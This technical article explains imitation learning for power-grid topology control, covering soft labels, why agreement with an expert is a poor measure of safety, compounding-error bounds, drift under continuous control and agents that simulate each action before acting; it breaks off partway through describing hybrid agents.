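*Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* uses those results to build soft labels. A hard label names a single action, while a soft label spreads a total of 100% over all actions according to how well each one works. The researchers used a 118-bus grid with 186 lines and a list of 2,030 actions. Their greedy expert works like the one that de Jong and colleagues used, but becomes active when a line exceeds 90% of its limit. If ρ(a) is the highest line loading that it calculates for action a, the action's effectiveness is e(a) = 1 − ρ(a), and its soft label is

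Ψ(a) = exp(e(a)/τ) / Σ exp(e(b)/τ),

where the sum runs over all available actions b. The temperature τ controls how widely the label spreads. The researchers set it to 0.01, so each extra percentage point of loading divides an action's share by e, or about 2.7.

Suppose that there are only three actions, and that they leave the highest loading at 0.82, 0.83 and 0.88.

| Action | ρ | e = 1 − ρ | e/τ | Relative to the best | Soft label |
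|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0.82 | 0.18 | 18 | 1 | 73.0% |
| G | 0.83 | 0.17 | 17 | 0.368 | 26.8% |
| H | 0.88 | 0.12 | 12 | 0.0025 | 0.2% |

A hard label would give F 100% and the others nothing. The soft label shows that G is nearly as good as F, but gives H almost nothing, although H also brings the grid below the 90% threshold. At this temperature, only actions close to the best one get a noticeable share. If the best action is several points ahead, the soft label is nearly the same as a hard one.

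The model has one output per action, and training minimises the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ Ψ(a) log(Ψ(a)/π(a)), which is zero when the model's probabilities π match the soft labels Ψ. Suppose one model gives G a probability of 90% and another gives H 90%, with each model giving the other actions 5% each. Under hard labels both have the same loss, −log 0.05 = 3.0, because both gave F only 5%. Under soft labels the loss is 1.63 for the model that prefers G and 2.40 for the one that prefers H, so training penalises the worse mistake more heavily.

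The researchers tested soft and hard labels in two kinds of neural network, using the same training data and list of actions. They ran the tests on 52 week-long scenarios, repeated with 20 random seeds. An agent scores 0 if it never acts and 80 if it completes every scenario, and it can earn up to 20 more points for low energy losses and operating costs.

| Agent | Mean score | Median survival (of 2,016 steps) |
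|---|---|---|
| Greedy expert | 37.91 | 1,014 |
| Feedforward network, hard labels | 37.54 | 1,020 |
| Feedforward network, soft labels | 40.73 | 1,113 |
| Graph network, hard labels | 38.28 | 1,048 |
| Graph network, soft labels | 43.84 | 1,293 |

Both networks performed about as well as the expert they had copied when trained on hard labels, and better when trained on soft labels. The graph network gained more. Its soft-label version beat its hard-label version by 5.6 points, which is more than the standard deviation between seeds of about 3.6 points for each agent. Even so, half of the soft-label version's runs ended by step 1,293, about four and a half days into the week.

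An imitation agent can outperform the expert it copies. *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* suggests that this happens because a model trained on soft labels learns which actions work in many situations and ranks those higher. The expert considers only the next five minutes and will choose an unusual arrangement for a tiny advantage, even if that arrangement causes trouble an hour later. A model that favours widely useful actions avoids some of these choices. This explanation is plausible, but the study didn't test it separately. The labels contain no information about later steps or about the loss of a line.

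These scores are for agents that checked their predictions in simulation before acting. All the learned agents worked down the model's ranking, simulating each action until they found one that brought every line below 90%. If none did, they did nothing. A wrong first choice therefore often led only to an extra simulation. The simulations may also favour soft labels, because an agent that works through a ranking benefits from good second and third choices, and hard labels provide no information about how to order them. Some of the improvement could come from better lower-ranked choices rather than better first choices. Measuring how much soft labels help an agent that acts on its first prediction would require repeating the comparison without the simulations.

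### Why agreement is a poor measure of safety

In experiments by de Jong and colleagues, the fully connected network disagreed with the expert on almost a quarter of test examples, yet an agent that carried out its predictions unchecked completed about 96% of days on the intact grid. The researchers suggest two reasons. First, many disagreements are harmless because several actions would have worked. Second, a difficult day can keep the agent busy for hours and add many unusual situations to the dataset, so errors from only a few such days lower the accuracy a lot.

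Prediction error has also been an unreliable guide to performance in robotics. Park and Levine (2026), in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery*, cloned scripted demonstrations of simulated robot arms handling objects. On two tasks, the loss on held-out data reached its minimum early and then rose, while the robot's success rate generally held steady or kept improving. The model with the lowest held-out loss performed much worse than the final one. Robot arms make many small continuous movements, so the finding may not apply to occasional switching in a substation. It is still a reason for caution, because de Jong and colleagues ended training once validation accuracy had stopped improving, and they don't report whether longer training would have produced better agents.

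For a grid, the most serious limitation of accuracy is that, like the loss, it does not measure an action's effects. With N test examples, each disagreement lowers accuracy by 1/N, whether the model's action would also have cleared the overload or would have sent line C to 173%. Soft labels only partly correct this during training. In the three-action example, if H left a line at 160% of its limit instead of 88%, the loss of the model that prefers H would rise only from 2.40 to 2.41, because H's share of the label was already close to zero.

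The fully connected network's 76.6% accuracy corresponds to about 13,800 disagreements with the expert among 59,150 test examples, but it doesn't measure how many of them would have endangered the grid. Simulating each wrong action and recording the highest line loading would at least identify those that cause an immediate overload. This check matters because the more accurate model can be the more dangerous one. A model that disagrees with the expert a quarter of the time but always picks another safe action never loses the grid through a bad choice, whereas one that agrees 99% of the time and makes a fatal choice in the remaining 1% would, at two decisions a day, lose the grid about once every fifty days.

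## What one wrong prediction does to the grid

De Jong and colleagues use the term "naive agent" for an agent that carries out every prediction without checking it. Most of its disagreements with the expert seem to do little harm, but occasionally a single wrong action causes the grid to fail. The damage depends on how the action changes the power flows and whether the agent can correct it in time.

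### Four outcomes of a disagreement

Take the earlier substation example, in which A and B bring power in and C and D carry it onwards, and suppose that C has only just become overloaded, at a loading of 1.07. The expert moves B and D to the second busbar, which leaves the highest loading at 0.87. A model that disagrees could do any of the following:

- It takes an equally good action, such as moving A and C instead. C then carries 650 amperes and D 550, so the highest loading is again 0.87.
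- It takes a worse but recoverable action, such as a switch at another substation that only lowers C's loading from 1.07 to 1.03. C is still overloaded, but the agent has one more decision before the simulator disconnects it.
- It takes a fatal action by moving D and the town. C's loading jumps to 1.73, and in the setup of Subramanian and colleagues the simulator disconnects it at once. Power from A and B then has no way out of the substation.
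- It fails to act. C stays at 1.07, and the agent has one more chance. If it misses that too, C disconnects and D has to carry 1,200 amperes, a loading of 1.6.

Whether an error is recoverable also depends on the agent. A program that simulates every action may recover from a situation where a clone fails.

The model's design can encourage the agent to wrongly do nothing. Suppose that in very similar situations the expert chooses equally often among three actions at one substation, each moving different objects. The model minimises its loss by giving each of these objects an output of about one third. No output then exceeds 0.5, so the agent does nothing, although any of the three actions would have worked.

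To tell the outcomes apart, researchers have to restore a situation, try different actions and compare the results. Liu and Tian (2026), in *Counterfactual Action-Conditioned Graph Prediction for Cascading-Failure Mitigation in Power Systems*, did this for 2,860 situations that followed the loss of one or two grid elements. They ran an average of eight versions of each situation, all starting from the same state. In each version they applied one action (doing nothing, shifting production between generators, or reconnecting a line) and then did not intervene for the rest of a five-step period. This method can make a recoverable mistake look fatal, because nobody tries to correct it.

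Liu and Tian then trained a model to predict the consequences of each action. It picked the better of two production shifts 80.6% of the time. Although it got almost one comparison in five wrong, a controller that used it lost the grid in 12.2% of test runs, only slightly more than the 11.1% for a reference that used the simulator. Doing nothing lost the grid in 53.3% of runs. Many of the wrong comparisons were probably between actions with nearly the same effect, since the test excluded only pairs whose effects on line loading differed by about a hundredth of a percentage point or less.

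Agents trained to copy another agent show a similar gap between how often they match its actions and how well they run the grid. In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026) trained two simple models to copy a reinforcement learning agent on the 14-bus grid. A decision tree matched the agent's preferred action in 78.3% of test situations, and a random forest, which combines many such trees, matched it in 63.3%. Yet each model completed 59 of 100 three-week episodes, while the original agent completed 37.

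The two copies must have chosen different actions in at least 15% of the test situations, but their total survival times differed by only two steps out of about 472,800. They probably rarely reached the situations on which they disagreed while running the grid, because frequent differences, even harmless ones, would probably have changed when some runs ended. The tree also made at least one error in an episode that it completed, when it briefly drove a line above 120% of its limit.

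### A toy cascade

This invented example shows the timing of a fatal error. Three identical parallel lines, each with a limit of 100 units, share 240 units of power equally, so each carries 80. A line elsewhere in the grid reaches 98% of its limit, so the agent runs its model. The model wrongly predicts a switching action that removes one of the three parallel paths.

| Time | What happens | Loading of the two remaining lines | Can a correction still save them? |
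|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00 | The agent removes one path | 0.80 before the switch | – |
| 08:05 | First overloaded step | 1.20 | Yes |
| 08:10 | Second overloaded step | 1.20 | Yes, for the last time |
| 08:15 | Third overloaded step, both lines disconnect | – | No |

If the agent restores the third path at 08:05 or 08:10, all three lines return to 80 units each. After 08:15 no path is left, and the customers at the other end lose power. The same mistake would have been harmless with only 180 units to carry, because the two remaining lines would have carried 90 each.

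The agent can undo its mistake only if the simulator's settings allow it. According to Grid2Op's *Parameters* documentation, substations have no cooldown by default. With the 15-minute cooldown that Subramanian and colleagues used, a substation switched at 08:00 stays locked until 08:15, which is too late. The agent would then have to find a remedy at another substation. An agent that controls generators could also move at least 40 units of production to the far side of the lines, which would bring both down to their limit, but an agent restricted to topology actions could not.

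The settings also affect how fast the failure spreads. Suppose one of the two remaining lines has a limit of 125 instead of 100. It carries 120 units, a loading of 96%, so it is not overloaded. At 08:15 the weaker line disconnects and the stronger one has to carry all 240 units, a loading of 192%. If the simulator immediately disconnects any line loaded above 150%, the grid is lost. With Grid2Op's example threshold of 200%, the line would hold a little longer and the agent would get another chance.

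A clone is less likely than the expert to use such chances well. At 08:05 it faces two overloaded lines in an arrangement that hardly ever occurs in the expert's recordings. Even in the split arrangements that the expert created, the models were right far less often than in the default topology. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of machine learning for physical systems, treats this as a general limit of cloning, because an agent's success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the situations it meets when it acts.

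The second chance may also add less than it seems to, because the grid at 08:10 looks almost the same as at 08:05. A model that always gives the same output for the same input will probably repeat its mistake. If the agent had a 60% chance of finding the correction at each step, two independent attempts would save the grid 84% of the time, but with attempts this similar the chance probably stays close to 60%.

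Human operators can also wrongly predict the effect of a switching action. On the evening of 4 November 2006, the German grid operator E.ON Netz switched off a high-voltage line without first checking N-1 security. About half an hour later, its neighbour RWE phoned to ask for action on a heavily loaded line between their grids. According to Cambridge Judge Business School (2024), E.ON's dispatchers decided to couple a busbar without first running a simulation. They expected this to lower the current by 80 amperes, but the current rose.

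The dispatchers also lacked information about how much current the line could carry before its protection disconnected it. UCTE's *Interim Report* (2006), the European grid operators' account of the disturbance that evening, notes that the protection devices at the two ends of the line had different settings. E.ON had paid no specific attention to this, although the flow on the line was very high.

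### How many days the naive agent loses

De Jong and colleagues measured the share of simulated days that each agent completed. They tested the naive agent with all three types of model:

| Days completed (%) | No outages | Random outages |
|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 59.80 | 46.57 |
| Naive agent, homogeneous graph network | 95.39 | 85.34 |
| Naive agent, fully connected network | 96.27 | 86.33 |
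| Naive agent, heterogeneous graph network | 96.69 | 87.76 |
| Greedy expert | 99.73 | 81.79 |
| N-1 expert | 100.00 | 92.39 |

Without outages, the naive agent with the fully connected network lost 3.73% of days, or about one in 27. The test scenarios contain roughly 5,600 days, so each copy of the model lost about 200 on average. Completing about 96% of days is a poor record for a power grid. The results for this network are identical to those in the 2024 study by de Jong and colleagues, so the two papers don't provide independent measurements of it.

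Nearly 60% of days needed no action, so much of the naive agent's success came on days when doing nothing would have been enough. The agent with the fully connected network kept the grid running on at least 91% of the remaining days. The figure would be higher if some of the days it lost were among those that needed no action.

With random outages, the same agent lost about one day in seven. It still did better than the greedy expert, although it ran no simulations. Its training data for the intact grid came from the N-1 expert, so it may have copied some of the ways that expert prepares for line outages. But the N-1 expert also lost 7.61% of days in these tests, so many of the naive agent's lost days may have had little to do with imitation errors.

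The 2024 study also tested the fully connected network with one line out for the whole day. Without line 2, the naive agent completed 97.69% of days, about two percentage points fewer than the greedy expert. The grid is harder to run without line 6, and there the agent completed 88.18%, more than six points fewer than the expert. A grid with less spare capacity probably leaves fewer acceptable alternatives and less room to recover from a bad choice.

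Surprisingly, the naive agent lost fewer days without line 2 than on the intact grid. This may be because it was copying the busier N-1 expert on the intact grid, so it may have faced more decisions each day and had more chances to make a mistake.

### How often a disagreement is fatal

The published figures give a rough estimate of how many days of operation the naive agent loses per disagreement with the expert. The N-1 expert took 51,716 actions over about 27,900 days, or 1.85 a day. If the naive agent makes as many decisions and disagrees with the expert 23.4% of the time, it disagrees 1.85 × 0.234 = 0.43 times a day. It loses 0.037 days per day of operation, which is 0.037 / 0.43 = 0.086 days per disagreement, or roughly one day for every twelve disagreements.

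The other two models give similar results:

| Model | Disagreement with the expert | Disagreements per day | Days lost | Disagreements per lost day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homogeneous graph network | 27.0% | 0.50 | 4.61% | 11 |
| Fully connected network | 23.4% | 0.43 | 3.73% | 12 |
| Heterogeneous graph network | 21.5% | 0.40 | 3.31% | 12 |

The estimate is rough, even though the ratios are similar. The five copies of the fully connected network differed enough that one standard deviation in either direction changes its ratio to one in nine or one in fifteen. All three rows also depend on the same assumptions.

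One assumption is that the agent makes decisions as often as the expert. It probably makes them more often, because a poor action can leave a line above the activity threshold, and the agent must then decide again five minutes later. The count of 51,716 may also omit situations in which the expert searched for an action and chose to change nothing, but the accuracy figure includes them. If the agent made twice as many decisions a day, the estimate would fall to about one in 23.

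Another assumption is that the overall accuracy applies to the intact grid. That figure is an average over both experts and seven versions of the grid, and the N-1 expert's 51,716 actions would make up about 18% of the dataset. De Jong and colleagues don't give a separate accuracy for the N-1 expert's decisions. If it were 90%, one disagreement in five would be fatal, and if it were 60%, one in twenty would be. The test examples also come from the experts' own runs, which may contain easier situations than the clone's runs do.

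The estimate also assumes that each lost day resulted from a disagreement with the expert. This is reasonable for the intact grid, where the N-1 expert completed every day. An agent that always made the same decisions would have done so too, so each lost day must include at least one disagreement. It may include several, though, and perhaps none of them would have ended the day on its own. The assumption fails with random outages, because the expert also loses days.

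De Jong and colleagues say the agents do well despite modest accuracy partly because some disagreements with the expert are harmless, and partly because a few difficult days produce many of the errors. If those days explain much of the result, the average of one lost day per twelve disagreements is a misleading estimate of the risk from a typical disagreement. Suppose an agent disagrees with the expert twelve times in a month, including ten times on the one day it loses. The average is still one lost day per twelve disagreements, but the two disagreements on ordinary days did no harm.

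When a model disagrees with the expert, its action may sometimes be better. De Jong and colleagues suggest that the models' bias against rare actions favours arrangements that work in a wide range of conditions over ones that are best only briefly. They proposed this to explain why agents that combine a model with simulation sometimes outperform the experts, but they did not test it.

### Whether one action is usually enough

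In both studies, de Jong and colleagues observed failures from a single wrong action but did not count them. They found that simulating each prediction before acting on it prevents about 70% of the lost days on the intact grid. This is indirect evidence of such failures, because on most of those days at least one harmful action would probably have shown its effect within a single five-minute step. Earlier mistakes may still have left the grid vulnerable.

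*Fault Detection for Agents on Power Grid Topology Optimization* (Lehna, Hassouna and colleagues, 2024) examined 39,635 failed runs on the larger 118-bus grid. The runs came from two reinforcement learning agents and one agent that did nothing, so none of the agents was a pure clone. The researchers grouped the runs by comparing the grid five minutes before failure with the grid at the start.

For the agent that did nothing, 56% of failures fell into a group in which lines had already begun to disconnect, with an average of nearly four lines out and a highest loading of 1.43. For the two agents that acted, about 60% of failures fell into a different group, with an average of 5.5 changed substations, less than one disconnected line and a highest loading of only 1.03. An operator watching only the line loadings would have had little warning that these grids were five minutes from collapse.

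This pattern fits sudden failure through a bad action, but it could have other causes. Agents that act will have changed more substations by the time they fail, whatever the cause. An opponent also disabled lines during the runs, and its attacks on one line accounted for 4,057 of the failures. Lehna and colleagues found that losing this line led to a cascade in under three steps and that failure was then certain.

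Their attempt to predict failures showed that warning signs can appear late. Five minutes before a failure, their best model assigned an average probability of 81% to the correct outcome, failure at the next step. Twenty-five minutes before, it assigned an average of 38% to the grid surviving.

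## How errors accumulate over a sequence of decisions

An imitation agent can fail to complete a day because of one fatal action, such as a switching operation that loads a line to 173% of its limit. It can also fail through drift, in which each error leaves the grid running but in an arrangement the expert would not have chosen. The training data has fewer examples similar to that arrangement, so the agent errs again. De Jong and colleagues suspected that drift was worse in their random-outage tests because the training data contained no sudden outages. They left a detailed analysis of their agents' behaviour to later work, so it remains unclear how common each kind of failure is.

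Simulating an action beforehand can reveal an immediate overload, but it does little to prevent a failure that builds up over several actions that each look acceptable.

### Replaying a lost day

A snapshot from just before a failure rarely shows whether one action or several caused it. In the failed runs that Lehna and colleagues examined, the agents that acted had typically changed five or six substations by then. Those changes could have been several good actions and one fatal one, or a string of mistakes. Their model predicted with 87% accuracy whether failure was imminent, but such a warning doesn't identify the cause either.

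A useful record contains everything the simulator needs to restart from any step: the topology, the cooldowns, the disconnected lines and how long each overload has lasted. It also contains the agent's action at each step and the action the expert would have taken in the same situation. Production and demand are fixed in advance in these simulations, so researchers could then replay the day with changes:

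1. Let the expert take over at each step in turn, and find the last step from which it still completes the day. The agent's action at that step made the failure inevitable.
2. Run the whole day again under the expert, but insert that one action at the same time of day.
3. If the grid still fails, the action was enough by itself. If the grid survives, the agent's earlier errors contributed.

The replay in step 2 is necessary because step 1 finds such an action on every lost day that the expert could have completed, including days lost through drift. Suppose the grid fails at 15:10, and the expert could have saved it by taking over at 14:55 but not at 15:00. If the agent's 14:55 action does no harm when inserted into the expert's own day, the problem was the grid arrangement that the agent had built up since the morning.

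### Where the square in the classical bound comes from

Without such replays, theory can still bound the damage. Ross and Bagnell proved the classical bound in 2010, and *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates it. In a run of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, the clone's expected total cost exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε, where ε is the share of situations in the expert's own runs in which the clone disagrees with the expert.

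The proof is short if neither the expert nor the clone acts at random. Start both in the same situation, with the same demand and weather. Until their first disagreement they take the same actions, so they also meet the same situations. Let εₜ be the probability that the clone disagrees at step t of the expert's run. The probability that the first disagreement happens at step t is then at most εₜ. From that step on, T − t + 1 steps remain, and each can cost at most 1 more than it would under the expert. This gives

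extra cost ≤ Σₜ εₜ (T − t + 1) ≤ T Σₜ εₜ = T × Tε = T²ε.

One factor T counts the steps at which the first error can occur, and the other counts the steps that this error can spoil.

An irreversible failure illustrates both factors. Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of error at each step. The table compares the expected number of steps lost when each error loses only the step on which it occurs with the number lost when the first error ends the run.

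| Length of run | Each error costs one step | First error ends the run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 0.10 | 0.53 |
| 20 steps | 0.20 | 1.97 |
| 40 steps | 0.40 | 7.23 |

Doubling the length doubles the loss in the middle column but nearly quadruples it in the right-hand one. The right-hand values are about half of T²ε, because an error late in the run affects only the few steps that remain. The loss approaches T²ε only if the errors are concentrated at the start. The loss can never exceed T, so *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) gives the limit as the smaller of T and T²ε.

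Ross and colleagues also prove a limit on the extra cost from errors that the expert could correct. If one wrong action adds at most u to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards, the extra cost over the whole run is at most uTε. The argument starts with the expert controlling all T steps and transfers them to the clone one at a time, from first to last. Each transfer adds at most u, and only if the clone disagrees with the expert at that step.

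If the expert needs only a few steps to repair any mistake, u is small and the loss grows in proportion to T. But this ε is the error rate in the situations that the clone reaches, and recordings of the expert don't measure it. Also, u is a maximum over all wrong actions, so one fatal switching action early in the day makes u nearly as large as T, even if every other error is harmless.

### What the bound allows on the grid

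When the bound is applied to the 14-bus grid, each five-minute step after the grid is lost counts as 1 and every other step as 0. A day has 288 steps, so the earlier rough estimate of 0.43 disagreements a day gives an ε of about 0.15%. This is an average over all steps, including the calm ones on which the agent and the expert both do nothing by rule. The bound then allows 288² × 0.0015, or about 125 lost steps a day.

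The naive agent with the fully connected network lost 3.73% of days. If all of those days had ended in the first five minutes after midnight, the agent would have lost an average of 0.0373 × 288, or about 11, steps per day. The true average must be lower, because at least some of those days will have ended later.

The bound is therefore too high by a factor of nearly 12, because it counts every disagreement as a lost day. That factor restates the earlier estimate of one lost day for every twelve disagreements, so it isn't independent evidence. If every disagreement did cause the agent to lose the day, and disagreements occurred independently, the agent would lose 35% of its days.

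On average, then, a disagreement shortens operation by at most about 25 steps, or two hours, while the worst one shortens it by a whole day. Most disagreements evidently have little effect, but the gap between the average and the worst case doesn't show how many were real mistakes that the agent later corrected. Measuring that would require replays.

Whether the loss grows with the square of the horizon depends partly on the unit of loss. Measuring the loss in days instead of steps turns the same bound into 0.43 lost days per day of operation, which is Tε. One of the two factors of T disappears because a blackout then counts once, however many hours it lasts.

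### When more recordings help

The bound T²ε is stated for a given error rate, ε. Later theorists studied how the loss depends on the number of recorded runs, N, which someone planning a dataset can choose.

Rajaraman and colleagues studied problems with a finite number of situations, S. They showed that the total reward of a clone of a deterministic expert falls short of the expert's by at most about ST²/N in expectation, where T is the number of decisions in a run and N is the number of demonstrated runs. No learning method can improve on this in the worst case, even if the learner can run the system itself and ask the expert for advice. In a situation that never came up, the learner knows neither what the expert would do nor what each action leads to. In the worst case, this lack of knowledge reduces its reward for the rest of the run.

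Ross and Bagnell showed that the T²ε bound is tight by constructing an example in which a clone with error rate ε does that badly. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that in this example ordinary cloning would copy the expert perfectly after a single recorded run. The example therefore proves how badly a clone with a given error rate can do, but not that training would produce such a clone.

The paper's worst case, in which loss grows with the square of the number of decisions T, rests on two assumptions that don't fit the power grid. The first is that each situation is a separate entry in a table, so experience with one is no help with another. A grid state consists largely of continuous measurements and practically never recurs exactly, so a clone is useful only if it generalises from similar states. The second assumption is that the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions.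 For a learner that does know, the paper describes a method whose loss grows with T^1.5 instead of T². Grid operators have power-flow simulators, so the T² limit need not apply to a method that uses an accurate one.

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, found conditions under which the length of the run drops out of the calculation. Their clone trains on log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the expert's action. For a deterministic expert, the expected shortfall is at most

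8R log(2|Π|/δ) / N,

with probability 1 − δ. Here R is the largest possible total reward in a run, and |Π| is the number of different policies that the training could choose from. T does not appear.

Foster and colleagues count whole runs instead of single steps, using the probability that the clone and the expert disagree at least once during a run. This probability is the same whichever of them is in control, because their runs are identical until the first disagreement. So it doesn't matter that the clone trains on the expert's situations and later meets its own. Training with log loss reduces this probability in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded runs, however long the runs are. For example, a thousand recorded days might reduce the chance of any disagreement during a day to 1%. If each day had twice as many steps, the guarantee would still be about 1%, so the error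 rate per step would have to be about half as high.

The classical bound still holds for a given ε. Longer runs allow more harm per error, but they also contain more examples to learn from. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the clone's shortfall as a share of total reward did not increase with the length of the run.

How well do the conditions fit the clones of the grid experts?

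- The same model has to serve all steps. This holds, because one network makes every decision of the day.
- The total reward must not grow with the length of the run. This holds if a completed day counts as 1 and a lost day as 0. If each step counts, R is 288 and the guarantee grows in proportion to T, though still not with its square.
- Training has to use log loss on the expert's action. The weighted loss that de Jong and colleagues used is related, but it scores each object separately.
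- The expert must be among the policies that the model can represent. This probably fails, because the experts used forecasts that the model never received.

The last condition is the most doubtful for grid control. When the expert lies outside the set of available policies, log loss can amplify errors again even in simple problems, according to *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (2025). The paper also shows that better methods exist in principle, but that computationally efficient methods can achieve only a limited improvement. For the grid, adding the forecasts to the inputs looks more promising than changing the loss function.

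One could instead treat the unpredictable part of the expert's choices as random. Foster and colleagues also cover random experts, but there the shortfall generally falls only with 1/√N, so halving it takes four times as many recordings. Their assumptions would still not hold exactly, because forecast errors persist over time, unlike truly random choices. The slower rate may be more relevant to recordings of human operators, who can respond differently to the same situation. Recording errors would add another difficulty. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) analyses experts whose answers are sometimes corrupted and finds that, without a further assumption, the guarantee again depends on the length of the run.

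Like accuracy, these guarantees treat harmless and fatal disagreements alike.

### Drift when the controls are continuous

All of this assumes that the clone can match the expert's action exactly, as it can when it picks a busbar arrangement from a list. An agent for redispatch or voltage control instead chooses a number, such as 212.4 megawatts, which will almost never match the expert's exactly. ε is therefore close to 1, and the classical bound is useless. How far the agent strays from the expert then depends on whether small deviations die out or grow over later decisions.

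*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that a clone's errors can grow exponentially with the length of the run, even in systems that are stable both on their own and under the expert's control. For example, suppose a generator's output is d megawatts away from its schedule, and 80% of that deviation would remain after five minutes without intervention. The expert corrects by another 0.3d, so only 50% remains. A clone that has learned the wrong sign pushes by 0.3d in the other direction, which leaves 110%, so the deviation grows by 10% every five minutes.

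The expert keeps deviations small, so d rarely exceeds 0.1 megawatts in the recordings. Within that range, the clone's action differs from the expert's by at most 0.06 megawatts, so its loss on the recordings is very low. When the clone is in control, however, a deviation of 0.1 megawatts grows to almost 10 within four hours. The failure in this example comes entirely from drift, with no single fatal action.

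More careful training could correct the sign in a case this simple, but the proof by Simchowitz and colleagues uses pairs of systems that a learner cannot reliably distinguish using the expert's recordings. Each system's expert would destabilise the other system. Doing nothing would keep both stable, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. Any clone that imitates well therefore risks amplifying its own errors in one of the systems.

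The result applies to clones whose output varies smoothly with the current state and involves no randomness, or only randomness that doesn't depend on the state. It may not apply to more complex policies. If the system may be unstable, no method that learns only from the expert's recordings can avoid exponential growth in errors in the worst case. Recordings that cover a wide enough range of situations prevent this growth because they show how the expert responds to larger deviations.

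Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, describe a form of stability in which two runs that start slightly apart, or receive slightly different inputs, converge at an exponential rate. They regard this as the continuous counterpart of being able to recover from a wrong action. If only the expert's control has this property, the clone's errors may still accumulate, because the clone may respond to a deviation differently.

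These are worst cases, not forecasts for a particular grid. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) gives a bound in which the error can grow as 2ᵀ over T steps, a factor of about a million after 20 steps. A generator would reach its maximum output long before that, and the shortfall would stop growing. The robot in the experiments by Foster and colleagues also had continuous controls, but the imitation agents controlling it did not get worse over longer runs.

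The equipment that carries out the clone's commands also affects the outcome. *Behavior Cloning Under PD Control* (Seo, 2026) analysed robots whose low-level controller moves the arm to the position the clone requests. Its upper bound on the risk of failure multiplies the clone's error on held-out data by how much the controller amplifies it, so the controller setting with the lowest error need not be the safest. Generators also have automatic controllers that follow a requested output or voltage, so a dispatch clone would need to be tested together with them.

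Topology control is less prone to this kind of drift, because line flows depend only on the current topology, production and demand. If the clone returns to the expert's topology after a mistake, with the same lines in service, the same cooldowns and the same overload times, the mistake has no further effect. The results for discrete actions therefore fit busbar switching, and those for continuous actions fit redispatch and voltage control. Redispatch can also be discrete, depending on the design. The dispatch program that Xu, Zhu and colleagues cloned adjusts generators in steps of 5% of their maximum, and a clone that had to choose among such steps would be making discrete decisions.

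### How resets and the activity threshold limit the damage

The T in these formulas can be the length of time an action continues to affect the outcome, rather than the full length of a run. Theorists call this the effective horizon. Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, use the term for endless runs in which each step counts slightly less than the one before. If each step counts 99% as much as the previous one, the effective horizon is 1/(1 − 0.99), or 100 steps. The worst-case loss from cloning grows with the square of the effective horizon. Their worst-case example contains states that the system can never leave.

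The midnight resets in the experiments by de Jong and colleagues limit the effective horizon to one day. Over 28 unbroken days, the agent would make about 12 errors in 8,064 steps, and the T²ε bound would allow about 98,000 lost steps, twelve times as many as the month contains. Resetting each day reduces the bound by a factor of 28, to about 125 lost steps per day, or 3,500 over the month.

If only the first decision of a day takes place in the default topology, decisions are easier for the network, on average, on days with fewer of them. The fully connected network's accuracy is 94.5% in the default topology and 61.3% in split topologies. This implies 0.055 + 0.387 = 0.44 expected disagreements with the expert on a day with two decisions and 0.055 + 3 × 0.387 = 1.22 on a day with four, nearly three times as many. Both accuracies come from the experts' own runs, so this increase would occur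 even without drift, and drift would add to it.

Part of this benefit exists only in the simulation, because the reset also restores a grid that the agent blacked out the evening before, so the blackout doesn't affect the following day. Operators could return a real grid to its default topology every night, and de Jong and colleagues note that earlier work found such reversals useful.

The activity threshold cuts the model's decisions from 288 a day to perhaps two. If the model ran at every step and acted wrongly in only 1% of the calm ones, it would add nearly three errors a day to the present 0.43. The threshold also interrupts drift, because a poor action that leaves every line's loading below 0.97 can't lead to another until the loading rises again. But the threshold doesn't undo the poor action, so the grid may stay in a poor arrangement for hours and have less spare capacity when demand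 rises.

### From one day to a month

Daily completion rates make an agent look more reliable than it is, because an operator needs the grid to survive every day. If days are independent, the chance of 28 days in a row without a failure is the daily rate raised to the power of 28.

| Agent and test | Days completed | 28 days without failure |
|---|---|---|
| Naive agent, no outages | 96.27% | 34% |
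| Verify agent, no outages | 98.95% | 74% |
| Naive agent, random outages | 86.33% | 2% |
| N-1 expert, random outages | 92.39% | 11% |

Both imitation agents in the table use the fully connected network. The verify agent simulates each prediction before acting on it. On the intact grid, this raises the daily completion rate by less than three percentage points but more than doubles the chance of a month without failure. To have a 99% chance of completing the month, an agent would have to complete 99.96% of days.

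The monthly figures are sensitive to small differences between models. The naive agent's daily success rate had a standard deviation of 0.9 percentage points across the five copies of the network. The chance of a month without failure is 27% if the daily rate is one standard deviation below the average, and 45% if it is one above.

Treating the days as independent is also a strong assumption. Consecutive days in a 28-day scenario may share a cold spell or a week of strong wind. If difficult days cluster in this way, more months pass without a failure. In the extreme case, where the agent fails on every day of a few bad months and on none in the others, the same daily failure rate would leave about 96% of months free of failures. Continuous operation would probably lower the share of failure-free months, because split substations would carry over into the next day and the agent would make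 more of its decisions in the topologies where it errs most.

The researchers could replace the first of these assumptions with a count of how many scenarios in the existing test runs contain no lost day. Those runs cover about 200 scenarios of 28 days each. Testing the effect of the midnight reset would require new runs without it.

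## Checking each predicted action before it is carried out

An imitation agent that simulates each predicted action before carrying it out can avoid many fatal switches. How much this helps depends on how much spare capacity the grid has and on what the agent does after it rejects an action.

### The verify agent and the hybrid agents

The verify agent that de Jong and colleagues tested does the following at each five-minute step:

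1. If the highest line loading is below 0.97, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, let the model predict an action and simulate that action one step ahead.
3. If the simulated highest loading is above 1 and also above the current one, do nothing. Otherwise, carry out the action.

The hybrid agents add a rule-based expert:

1. If the highest line loading is below 0.97, do nothing.
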